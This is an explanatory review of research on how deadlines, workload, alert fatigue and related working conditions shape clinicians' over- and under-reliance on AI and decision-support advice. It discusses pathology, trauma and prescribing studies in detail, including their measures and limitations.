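# How time pressure, teams and accountability shape clinicians' reliance on AI

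## What does it mean for a clinician to rely on AI, and what counts as context?

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician advice, a risk score or an alert about a particular patient. Hospitals and general practices use these systems to check prescriptions, interpret electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), estimate the risk of cancer and warn when a patient is getting worse. Older systems apply rules written by experts, while newer ones use statistical models trained on patient records or images. People usually mean the newer kind when they talk about clinical AI. The software usually advises and a clinician decides, so much of the benefit or harm to the patient depends on what the clinician does with the advice.

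On a crowded ward, for example, software scans the vital signs and laboratory results in the electronic record and issues an alert that one patient is at high risk of sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and delay in treating it is dangerous. The patient's nurse is also looking after seven others, one of them due for a scan. An hour ago she thought this patient was recovering normally from surgery, which would also explain the raised pulse. She can call the doctor at once, close the alert and carry on with her round, or examine the patient again and review the results before doing either. The examination would take perhaps ten minutes. Those ten minutes are the verification cost, the time and effort needed to check whether a piece of advice is right.

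### Reliance and trust

Reliance is how far a clinician's decision follows the AI's advice. Trust is the clinician's attitude to the system, and it can differ from reliance. A nurse who distrusts an alert may still call the doctor because calling is quicker than examining the patient. She may also close an alert she trusts, without acting on it, because the patient is due at the scanner.

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) measured trust and reliance separately. Fifty-nine nurses and nine physicians each read 21 short fictional cases, each with a recommendation from a language model. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and answered three questions about how much they trusted it. They trusted the wrong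 ones less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale after statistical adjustment, but still accepted half of them (374 of 748). They also rejected 112 of the 680 right ones (16.5%). This was a pilot study with a paid online panel whose members reported their own professions, and the researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections, so the percentages are weak evidence about real wards. Still, the results suggest that surveys of clinicians' trust may be a poor guide to their behaviour.

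Both kinds of error appear in those figures. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring correct advice. Whether the nurse over-relies therefore depends on whether the patient has sepsis, so a hospital that knows only how often its staff accept alerts cannot tell good use from bad. Under-reliance has several names. *The Safety and Quality of Decision Support Systems* (Coiera, Westbrook and Wyatt, 2006) calls ignoring a relevant alert an error of dismissal. Health Education England's guidance for the National Health Service, *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning*, distinguishes aversion bias, a general scepticism towards AI, from rejection bias, the habit of rejecting a recommendation without due thought when it contradicts one's own intuition.

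### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the usual definition from Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This bias leads to omission errors, where the clinician misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, where the clinician acts on wrong advice.

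A commission error would be starting sepsis treatment on a patient who is only recovering from surgery, because an alert flagged sepsis and nobody checked further. An omission error would be a nurse passing by a patient who has sepsis because no alert appeared. Staff interviewed by Health Education England warned of this second error, cautioning that people under pressure may come to read the absence of a flag as a sign of low risk. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) found both errors in a simulated prescribing task. Wrong decision support raised omission errors by between 24.5% and 33.3%, depending on the version of the task, and commission errors ranged from 51.7% to 65.8%.

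Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, and automation bias is one way this happens. A nurse who examines the patient, reads every result and still agrees with a false alert has over-relied on it, but she has not shown automation bias, because she did not substitute the alert for her own judgment.

Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its error rate warrants. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental work, found that it arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A doctor who has stopped looking at the raw heart tracing because the printed interpretation is nearly always right is complacent even on shifts when the printout contains no error. Automation bias, by contrast, appears when the clinician makes a decision. In practice researchers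 often cannot separate the two, since a missed problem looks the same whether the clinician had stopped checking or had taken the lack of an alert to mean that nothing was wrong. Kate Goddard, whose 2012 doctoral thesis on automation bias in prescribing contains one of the main reviews of the field, remarked that the literature had never given complacency a good working definition.

This vocabulary comes from aviation. Psychologists studying cockpit automation described automation bias before anyone looked for it in medicine, and about a third of the 74 studies in Goddard's review were aviation studies. The aviation results already disagreed on basic points. Two studies by Skitka and colleagues found more commission than omission errors, while one by Mosier and colleagues in 1997 found a 55% omission error rate and no commission errors. *Check the box!*, another study of hiring software,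 recounts that flight-simulator researchers also tested early on whether the bias changed when participants were responsible for their performance or when a crew replaced a single pilot. Medical researchers adopted the terms and some of the questions, but a nurse with eight patients does rather different work from a pilot monitoring one aircraft.

### How researchers measure reliance

When a decision has a right and a wrong answer, the cleanest measure of the influence of wrong advice is the negative consultation, in which a clinician changes a correct first judgement to a wrong one because of the advice. Goddard pointed out that counting how often people agree with wrong advice overstates its influence, because some of them would have made the same mistake without it.

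For estimates on a scale, such as a probability, researchers use the weight of advice, the share of the distance from first estimate to advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose the nurse first puts the chance of sepsis at 40%, the software gives 60%, and she settles on 50%. The weight of advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 10 / 20 = 0.5, which means she moved halfway toward the software's estimate. A value of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a value of 1 would mean she adopted it.

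The weight of advice fails in some ordinary situations. If the doctor's first estimate and the software's advice are both 40%, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, had to leave out 7% of their responses for this reason. Yet advice that agrees with a doctor can still have an influence, which the measure misses. In the same experiment, doctors became surer of their estimates the closer the algorithm's estimates were to their own. When the two numbers nearly coincide, the ratio becomes erratic. For example, a first estimate of 40%, advice of 41% and a final estimate of 43% give a weight of 3. Researchers commonly cap values at 0 and 1, but Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, object that capping can skew the average and hide the true size of the effect.

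A more serious limit is that the formula doesn't account for the patient's real risk. The nurse's move from 40% to 50% scores 0.5 whether the real risk is 60%, in which case she halves her error, or 40%, in which case she introduces an error of ten points. A score of 0.5 is best when the adviser and clinician are about equally good. The best weight on the advice is higher if the system is much better than the clinician and lower if it is much worse.

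### The older baselines

Researchers often cite three estimates of how strongly automated advice sways clinicians. All three predate the current generation of AI, and each has a narrower basis than its wide use suggests.

*Automation bias*, a review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), reports that negative consultations, in which clinicians switch from a right answer to a wrong one after consulting a system, occur in 6 to 11% of cases. The review came from Goddard's doctoral research, and the thesis describes the four studies behind the range. Friedman and colleagues (1999) found that diagnostic software led clinicians from a right answer to a wrong one in 6% of cases and from a wrong one to a right one in 12%. Berner and colleagues (2003) counted 21 harmful switches in 272 cases, or 8%. Westbrook and colleagues (2005) found a rate of 7%, while the share of correct answers rose from 29%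 to 50%. McKibbon and Fridsma (2006) reported 11%, but their physicians were consulting electronic reference sources of their own choice, which are quite different from a sepsis alert. None of the four studies controlled for second thoughts, so nobody knows how many right answers the same people would have abandoned without consulting anything. Still, the range has held up reasonably well. Rosbach and colleagues found a rate of about 7% among 28 pathology experts working with AI.

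The second figure is a 26% higher risk of a wrong decision when the advice is wrong. Rosbach and colleagues credit it to a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, but the calculation is in Goddard's thesis, which pooled four experiments from 1995 to 2009. In three of them participants read electrocardiograms, and in the fourth nurses checked infusion orders. Participants with erroneous computer output made errors on 231 of 427 opportunities (54%), and those without it on 172 of 407 (42%). The pooled risk ratio was 1.26, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.11 to 1.44. The erroneous output added about 12 percentage points to an error rate that was already high because the cases were hard. Goddard called the analysis small and indicative, but others often omit that qualification when they repeat the number.

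The third is a mean weight of advice of 0.54 among general practitioners. Pálfi and colleagues asked 157 British GPs to estimate the chance of colorectal cancer in 20 fictional patients, showed them the estimate from QCancer, an established risk calculator, and let them revise. The average is high for this research. In the first study to report the index, people who received advice from other participants mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3, and *Advice taking in medical decision making* (Kostopoulou, 2026) still lists the discounting of advice among the most consistent findings in the field. But the GPs' average reflects a mixture of ignoring the advice and adopting it outright much more than it reflects compromise. The doctors kept their original estimate in 29% of responses, adopted the algorithm's in 27%, and ended up near the middle in only 12%.

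Measured reliance varies between tasks. *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer* (Bruun, White and colleagues, 2022) gave 283 palliative care clinicians identical survival estimates and told half of them that the source was an algorithm and half that it was a clinician from another profession. On average, clinicians gave the estimates a weight of 0.44 when they were told the source was an algorithm and 0.31 when they were told it was a clinician. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a much larger effect in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very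 experienced ones. There is no single rate of over-reliance, because it depends on the task, on how often and how plausibly the system errs, and on who is using it.

### The conditions of work

Reliance also depends on the circumstances in which the advice arrives, which the baseline studies mostly left out. The GPs in Pálfi's study answered online, in two sessions on different days, about fictional patients. Four groups of conditions distinguish the situation of the nurse on the ward from theirs.

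- **Time.** Time pressure means having less time for a decision than the clinician would otherwise take. A ten-minute check is a small matter on a quiet morning and a large one when the scanner is waiting.
- **Workload and stress.** Workload is the total demand of the tasks a clinician handles at once or over a shift. Interruptions, tiredness and stress belong with it, as does alert fatigue, the falling response to alerts after exposure to many that needed no action.
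- **Team.** Nurses, junior doctors, consultants and pharmacists see the same advice, pass it on and comment on it. Goddard's review excluded studies of group decisions, so its conclusions concern people deciding alone.
- **Accountability.** This is the expectation of having to justify a decision to someone who can reward or punish, such as a manager, a senior colleague or a court. Liability, the legal responsibility for harm to a patient, is narrower: the nurse may have to explain a closed alert to her ward manager when no one has come to harm and no one will sue.

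Goddard and colleagues listed workload, task complexity and time constraint among the influences on automation bias, and stressing users' accountability among the possible remedies. These influences seldom occur alone, and Goddard and colleagues noted that the categories overlap, since time pressure can make a workload heavier. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, an article on the risks of machine learning in medicine, describes the people least likely to catch a system's errors as those who work with a generally reliable system, have several tasks running at once and are at the end of their shift. It is common for all three conditions to apply to one person on a hospital ward.

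Suppose a hospital finds that its nurses follow more sepsis alerts at night. On the night shift, each nurse is more tired and has more patients, with less time for each. There may be no senior doctor nearby to ask, and if she closes an alert, hers is the only name on the record. Any of these could explain the difference. They could also partly cancel out, because a nurse in a hurry may choose the quickest response but check again if she expects to be questioned about it later. A small overall change could therefore result from two large effects in opposite directions. The patients who deteriorate at night may also be different, in which case nurses would be right to follow some of the additional alerts.

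An experiment can in principle separate the effects of the conditions by changing one and holding the others constant. But four conditions, each either present or absent, make 16 combinations, which is a lot for studies that recruit a few dozen clinicians. Even a single condition is easy to confound with something else. Choudhury and colleagues gave one group 45 seconds per case and the other no limit, but the groups also read different cases, so the researchers rightly did not attribute any difference between them to the time limit.

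## Does time pressure make clinicians follow AI more, or less?

Time pressure can make people rely more on automated advice, or less. The effect seems to depend on how much work it takes to accept the advice and whether people see it before or after forming their own view. Most of the evidence comes from lay people doing puzzles and estimation tasks. In the clearest test with clinicians, 28 pathology experts relied slightly more on an AI system when a timer was running.

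### How a deadline could change reliance

Clinicians have less time to check advice when they face a deadline. If a patient is due for a scan, a nurse who gets a sepsis alert has to call the doctor or close the alert without knowing whether it is right. When accepting advice is the fastest way to finish, for example because the software has already filled in a dose, time pressure should make clinicians accept more advice, whether it is right or wrong. But accepting sometimes takes longer. If the nurse has to take blood and set up a drip every time she accepts an alert, she saves more time by closing it.

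A deadline also favours whichever judgement came first. Anchoring is the pull that a first piece of information has on later judgements. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual account, in which people start from the anchor, adjust away from it with mental effort, and may stop adjusting sooner when they are short of time. The anchor can be either the software's advice or the clinician's own first impression.

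Suppose a doctor's own reading of a case points to a risk of 30%, the software gives 60%, and with plenty of time she would settle on 40%, a weight of advice of 0.33. If she sees the software's figure first, she works down from 60%, and a deadline that stops her halfway leaves her at 50%, a weight of 0.67. If she forms her own view first, she works up from 30%, and the same deadline leaves her at 35%, a weight of 0.17. In this example, the deadline either doubles or halves the influence of the advice, depending on which figure she starts from.

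When the advice comes first, both effects point towards more acceptance, because the advice is the anchor and checking it takes time. When the clinician has already reached an answer, keeping it is as quick as accepting the advice, so a deadline no longer gives her much reason to accept. The nurse decided an hour before the alert that her patient was recovering normally, so the less time she has, the more likely she may be to keep that judgment.

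### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Pathologists often have to estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because genetic tests need enough tumour DNA to work. Direct DNA sequencing, for example, needs at least 25% tumour cells. If a pathologist wrongly places a sample above this threshold, the test may give a false negative and misdirect the patient's treatment. Counting the cells would be more accurate but takes too long for routine work, so pathologists judge by eye, and their estimates vary a good deal.

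Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, used this task to test the effect of a time limit. The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two pathology residents and one other member of pathology staff, and 15 of them had more than 15 years' experience. Working online, they estimated the tumour cell percentage in 20 image patches, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI system's estimate on the screen. The system was a real cell-detection model, so participants saw realistic errors. It was very accurate on about half of the images and greatly overestimated or underestimated the percentage on the others.

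Half of the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2025) explain how they chose this limit in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, a second paper on the same experiment. They calculated that a person needs about seven seconds to enter an estimate, but pilot participants found a seven-second timer too fast, so they used the average time of the fastest pilot participant. A bar changed colour as the seconds ran out, and the image and the AI's output blurred after three quarters of the time. Participants could still submit an answer after the countdown ended.

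The same researchers published a fuller analysis in 2026. The table gives the main results from the first paper and the model weights from the later one.

| Measure | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error working alone (percentage points) | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| Mean error with AI (percentage points) | 11.74 | 12.23 |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Mean error in the negative consultations (percentage points) | 19.42 | 27.79 |
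| Mean reliance on the AI (0 to 1) | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Model weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Model weight on the expert's own first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |

To count negative consultations, Rosbach and colleagues treated an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of the 25% threshold. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (6.8%), an expert who had been right switched to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. These negative consultations can only happen when the expert starts out right and the AI is wrong, so the rate among such cases must have been higher than 6.8%. In 29 other estimates, correct AI advice moved an expert from the wrong side to the correct one.

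The number of negative consultations was the same with and without the time limit, at 19 in each half of the data. But with counts this small, the experiment could easily have missed an effect. A rough calculation that treats the estimates as independent gives the difference of zero a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. The true rate under time pressure could have been as high as 11% or as low as 3%.

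The errors in these cases were about eight percentage points larger on average under the time limit, and the researchers concluded that time pressure appeared to make automation bias more severe. This is weak evidence, because the individual errors varied widely, with standard deviations of 17 and 21 points, and two groups of 19 such errors could easily differ by eight points by chance. The researchers gave only descriptive statistics here because so few cases were left.

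The result for reliance is firmer, because it draws on every participant's estimates and compares each person with themselves. The researchers did not use the plain weight of advice. They used a version that always lies between 0 and 1:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

This measure equals the weight of advice when the final estimate lies between the first estimate and the advice. Mean reliance rose from 0.49 without the time limit to 0.55 with it (p < 0.01). In the 2026 analysis, Rosbach and colleagues left out cases where the first estimate, the advice and the final estimate were identical, and got 0.48 and 0.54 (p = 0.017). Based on the first paper's test statistic, the true rise is probably between 0.02 and 0.10. The practical effect is small. If an expert's first estimate and the AI's estimate are 20 points apart, an extra 0.06 of reliance moves the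 final answer 1.2 points closer to the AI's.

The 2026 analysis also used a linear mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for some people giving higher estimates than others. It predicts the final estimate from two numbers:

final = constant + a × first estimate + b × AI estimate + an adjustment for each participant

Without the time limit, the experts gave more weight to their own first estimate (0.57) than to the AI's (0.41). With the limit, they weighted the two almost equally (0.50 and 0.48). However, the researchers fitted separate models to the hurried and unhurried estimates, and did not report a test of whether the weights differed between the two conditions by more than chance.

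Some of the apparent rise may not be reliance. Nobody estimated the images twice without AI, so the researchers could not tell how much the experts would have changed their answers anyway. If an expert first says 40%, ignores an AI estimate of 60%, and then says 45%, the formula gives a reliance of 0.25. If she then says 50% instead, it gives 0.5. Even a move away from the advice, from 40% to 30%, scores 0.25, where the ordinary weight of advice would be −0.5. People's estimates probably vary more when they are rushed, and that alone would raise the measure. The regression has a similar weakness, because a hurried first estimate reflects the expert's opinion less accurately and would therefore get less weight.

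Relying more on the AI under time pressure may also have been sensible, because the experts' own estimates got worse and the AI's did not. When the experts worked alone, their mean error rose from 13.55 to 15.29 points with the timer running. With AI, it rose by only about half a point, but the experiment was too small to show that the AI reduced the effect of the time limit (p = 0.46 for the interaction).

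The experts could also tell good advice from bad to some extent. The model weight on the AI's estimate was 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, compared with 0.30 when it was further away. That comparison pooled hurried and unhurried estimates, so it doesn't show whether the timer made them worse at this.

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach and colleagues examined 216 estimates in which the expert and the AI had erred in the same direction. For every ten points between the expert's first estimate and the AI's, the expert's final estimate was still about 6.5 points from the AI's without a time limit and 5.6 points with one. The researchers had expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, the preference for information that agrees with what one already believes. They interpreted the result as a sign that time pressure weakened it, perhaps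 because hurried experts accept advice whether or not it matches their own view. But any general rise in reliance on the AI would also bring final estimates closer to the AI's, so the result is largely another measure of overall reliance rather than separate evidence about confirmation bias. The difference between the two figures is also small enough to be chance.

With 28 participants, the study can show that a fairly consistent effect exists among people like these, but not how large it is with much precision, or whether it holds for other people and tasks. The participants came from the researchers' own professional network and were mostly very experienced. Reliance fell by 0.06 for each step up in four experience bands, and juniors might also respond differently to a timer. The researchers also point out that pathologists normally feel time pressure as a pile of specimens to finish by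 the end of the day. They can then spend longer on hard cases and make up the time on easy ones, which a countdown on every image does not allow.

### Advice first or own judgement first

In the second round of the pathology experiment, the AI's estimate appeared together with the image. The experts had made their own estimates two weeks earlier and may well have forgotten them. For the purpose of anchoring, then, the advice came first, and the anchoring account predicts that reliance rises under time pressure in that case.

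*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments with lay participants, which suggest that time pressure can make people stick with whichever answer came first, the AI's or their own. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI prediction of a student's performance at the start of each task. Those who had more time were more likely to move far enough away from wrong predictions. Cao and colleagues showed people the AI's recommendation only after they had made their own decisions, in tasks that involved spatial reasoning and estimating counts. Those who had more time were more likely to change their minds and accept the recommendation.

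The order of advice could explain this contrast, but the two experiments also used different tasks and different people, and either could have contributed. Swaroop and colleagues describe Cao's results as more mixed, with reliance rising in some conditions and falling in others, depending on the task and on when in the decision the time pressure began. Expertise may matter too. According to Rosbach and colleagues, Rastogi's participants moved away from the AI's predictions more effectively when they knew something about the task. Neither experiment included domain experts, so clinicians working in their own specialty might anchor less on advice than these participants did.

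A better test varies the order within one task, as Swaroop and colleagues did with lay people in the United States recruited through a crowdsourcing website. Participants played doctors choosing medicines for sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and its own set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and a short explanation at once. Others answered first, then saw the AI's input and could revise their answer. Another group saw a random mixture of the two along with some cases without AI, and a smaller group worked without AI throughout. The AI recommended the best medicine in about 60% of cases, an acceptable but inferior one in 20% and a wrong one in 20%.

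The researchers created time pressure with two timers, one for the whole session and one that suggested a limit of 60 seconds per alien. They measured over-reliance as the share of wrong or inferior recommendations a participant followed, which is slightly broader than following wrong advice.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, alternating between timed and untimed. Over-reliance rose slightly under time pressure, from 0.51 to 0.56 when the advice came first and from 0.37 to 0.42 when it came second. The rise for advice-first participants was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Once people had worked with a timer, they kept up the faster pace in later untimed blocks, so those blocks do not measure how people behave when they have never been hurried.

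So the researchers ran a second experiment with 316 new participants, who each worked for 20 minutes either with timers throughout or without any. This time, people who saw the advice first over-relied on it significantly more under time pressure than without it (p = 0.008). With timers, they also over-relied more and worked faster than people who gave their own answer before seeing the advice. Without timers, the two groups did not differ reliably in speed or over-reliance.

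Yet accuracy was about the same whichever way people received the advice, with or without timers. Someone who follows the AI readily will copy both its mistakes and its right answers, and in this task the gains and losses seem to have roughly cancelled out. Under time pressure, showing the advice first therefore saved time without measurably reducing the number of correct prescriptions. But following a wrong recommendation for an alien only loses a point, while a missed bleed can kill a patient. A hospital could not assume the same result, because the balance depends on how often the system errs and how much harm each kind of error does.

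Habits carried over from timed blocks could also have affected the pathology experiment, because the pathologists worked under both conditions, one after the other, within each round. If some of them kept up the hurried pace after the timer was gone, the difference between the conditions would look smaller than it was. The researchers varied which condition came first, which keeps the order from consistently favoring one condition but does not stop habits from carrying over.

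Older research on automation outside medicine also conflicts. Rosbach and colleagues cite Rice and colleagues (2008) as finding that people relied more on automation under time pressure, and Rieger and Manzey (2022) as finding that they relied on it less. In their confirmation-bias paper, Rosbach and colleagues also cite a later study by Rieger and Manzey, on visual search, as part of their support for the claim that time pressure can lead people to follow a system uncritically. If the same two researchers can get different results from different tasks, the conflict probably has more to do with the details of the work than with time pressure itself. These details include the order of advice, the reliability of the aid and the difficulty of checking it.

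### Injured children and a running clock

Emergency teams work under far tighter time limits than pathologists, and they usually form an opinion before any software can produce a recommendation. Mastrianni and colleagues studied this situation in an online experiment about paediatric trauma resuscitation, the first minutes of hospital treatment for a badly injured child. The 35 participants were surgeons, emergency and critical care physicians and one nurse practitioner from six American health systems. Sixteen were surgical residents, doctors still in training.

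Each participant worked through 12 vignettes based on real patients. In each one, an audio recording of about a minute and a half gave the ambulance crew's report and then the examination findings. Participants had until 30 seconds after the recording ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed neurosurgery. The researchers picked cases in which at least one of these decisions was a close call.

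Participants had no AI in three vignettes. In three others, a display collected the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted abnormal values. In the remaining six, the same display also showed a risk estimate and a recommendation for each decision after the recording ended. The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its errors, and made three of the 12 recommendations wrong.

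Participants' odds of making a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the information and recommendations as with no AI (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With the information display alone, the odds were 1.26 times as high, but the interval (0.79 to 1.98) is consistent with no effect. Neither kind of support slowed participants down. These results cover 816 decisions by 34 participants and exclude one who had trouble playing the videos.

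The cause of the improvement is less clear. The difference between the two AI displays was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The displays were identical until the recording ended, yet participants who settled their answers before then were right 64% of the time in the vignettes with recommendations and 55% of the time in those with information only, which suggests that something besides the recommendations contributed.

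Many participants decided before they saw any recommendation. They gave about half of their first answers after hearing only the ambulance report and the vital signs, before the main examination findings. In a third of the decisions for which the system had a recommendation, they had answered and moved on to the next patient before the recommendation appeared.

Those who did see a recommendation mostly kept the answer they already had. In 66 decisions, a participant had already chosen a wrong answer when a correct recommendation appeared, and they changed it in only 15. In 31 decisions, a participant had the right answer when a wrong recommendation appeared, and they switched to a wrong answer in only two. Under-reliance was therefore much more common than over-reliance. Twelve participants later said they had ignored the recommendations altogether. Others valued being contradicted. One emergency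 physician wrote that disagreement "forces me to stop and think".

The anchoring account predicts that hurried people who decide before they see the advice will hold on to their first answer. But every participant had a time limit on every vignette, so the experiment cannot show that time pressure made them do so. Experienced clinicians might hold on to their first answers just as firmly with an hour to think. Participants might also have distrusted the system because it was unfamiliar and the researchers had warned them that it sometimes made mistakes. The time limit was not very tight, since participants ran out of time in only eight of the 816 decisions. To isolate the effect of time pressure, the researchers would have needed to give some participants the same vignettes without a time limit.

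The type of work largely determines whether clinicians see the AI's advice before forming their own judgement. In pathology and radiology, software can analyse an image before the doctor opens it, so the doctor can see its answer immediately. In a resuscitation room, the software receives each finding when the team does or later, and the team starts forming a view as soon as the ambulance crew speaks. If the anchoring account is right, the same shortage of time should make pathologists follow AI more and trauma teams follow it less. Neither experiment tested that prediction, because the pathologists always had the advice from the start and the trauma teams always worked under time pressure.

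## What do workload, interruptions, fatigue and stress do to the use of AI advice?

Unlike a deadline, which limits the time for one decision, workload, interruptions, fatigue and stress build up over a shift and can change even a decision that has no time limit. A nurse may have half an hour before her patient goes to the scanner and still not look properly at a sepsis alert, because she has a drug round to finish, two relatives are waiting to speak to her and she has already worked nine hours.

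Workload, interruptions, fatigue and stress can lead to both over-reliance and under-reliance on AI advice. People who supervise an automated system while doing other tasks tend to miss its faults, which is over-reliance. Clinicians who get many alerts dismiss most of them, which is sometimes under-reliance. This evidence is less direct than the evidence on deadlines. The laboratory studies of missed faults used gauges rather than patients, and the large studies of alerts mostly concern rule-based drug warnings. The main studies of fatigue and acute stress involved no automated advice.

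### Missed faults in a simulated cockpit

Much of what psychologists know about complacency comes from experiments in which people monitored gauges while doing other tasks. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes one in which 24 adults worked on a simplified flight simulation with three tasks on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pumped fuel between tanks to keep the main ones at a set level, and watched four temperature and pressure gauges, pressing a key when a pointer drifted from its normal position.

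A computer monitored for faults. When it detected one, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to notice. There were 16 faults in every ten-minute block. In one group, the computer caught 14 faults in every block for half the participants and nine for the other half. In a second group, it alternated between 14 and nine from one block to the next. The researchers told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but also warned them that the computer was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

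The group whose computer's reliability changed was soon catching more than 80% of the faults that the computer missed. The group whose computer's reliability stayed constant did significantly worse from the second block onwards, although both groups had done equally well when they watched the gauges without help. When the computer stopped catching faults altogether in the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but never matched the other group. It made no significant difference whether their computer had caught 14 faults or nine, though these subgroups were small. People have plenty of reason to keep checking when a computer misses seven faults in ten minutes, so this group's behaviour fits the definition of complacency well.

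In a 1993 journal article, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported the same contrast between constant and variable reliability, and added a condition in which watching the gauges was the only task. In that condition, participants caught faults very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied. They supervised the computer poorly only when its reliability was constant and they had other tasks to do, which is a fair description of working on a ward with good monitoring software.

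Some of this complacency probably came from following instructions, since the researchers had told participants to put the other two tasks first. But hospitals give nurses much the same instruction when they install software to free them for other work. Automation also freed up attention in another experiment in the 1992 report, where participants watched the gauges more accurately when the computer took over the joystick task, although the benefit faded with practice.

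### Alert fatigue

Complacency makes clinicians miss problems that the software did not flag, and alert fatigue makes them dismiss its warnings about other problems. Both can easily occur in a busy hospital, for example when a doctor clicks away drug warnings all morning and assumes that a prescription with no warning must be safe.

Researchers disagree about what causes alert fatigue. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. The first is overload, in which clinicians get more alerts than they have time or attention to sort into useful and useless. The second is desensitisation, in which clinicians respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it. The researchers used the records of 112 primary care doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New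 York, from January 2010 to June 2013. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year, such as a notice that a patient was due for a vaccine, and accepted about 19% of them. The clinician also received about 1,000 warnings a year about drug interactions and allergies, and accepted almost none.

Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, with the acceptance rate 30% lower for each additional reminder. The rate was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. Newly introduced reminders did not lose their effect over time, which is evidence against desensitisation, but that test covered only six reminders and 46 clinicians.

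In Ancker and colleagues' study, the number of patients and visits a clinician had per year made no difference to how often they accepted alerts. This is a weak test of workload, because a full-time doctor has about twice as many visits as a half-time colleague without being any busier when an alert appears. The results also don't fit the simple idea that more alerts overload clinicians, since those who got more drug warnings per visit accepted more of their reminders. A repeated reminder is probably less useful than a new one, so clinicians who ignored repeats may have been right to.

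Earlier studies also conflict. Ancker and colleagues cite one in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks, which is consistent with desensitisation. They also cite a systematic review that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the percentage overridden.

The timing of alerts seems to matter too. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. One participant said they felt no fatigue because the alerts were so poor that nobody relied on them. Nurses have a similar problem with wearable monitors. Of the 48 studies that examined alerting in the review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised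 Adults*, 30 reported mainly negative effects. In some of them, staff had deliberately switched alarms off.

### Why override rates mislead

An override is a decision to continue despite an alert. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies with data from 2000 to 2017 and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018), in *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, observed prescribers on three cardiology wards at an English hospital and found that they overrode 69% of 199 alerts. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* reports an override rate of 63.8% for 102,887 alerts in an academic emergency department.

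Override rates, like acceptance rates, do not separate mistakes from good decisions. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists, doctors and others checked the records afterward, and the share of overrides they judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% across studies. The table uses three of these studies to show how little an override rate reveals about whether the overrides were appropriate. Its last column multiplies each override rate by the share of overrides judged inappropriate.

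| Setting and period | Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatients, 2009–2011 | Dose in kidney disease | 78.2% | 29.4% | 55 |
| Academic medical centre, November–December 2013 | Several drug alerts | 96.2% | 84.5% | 15 |
| Intensive care, September 2016–April 2017 | Dose range | 93.0% | 88.8% | 10 |

The outpatient doctors overrode the smallest share of alerts but made by far the most mistakes when they did. A hospital that tried to improve safety by lowering its override rate could therefore focus on the wrong alerts.

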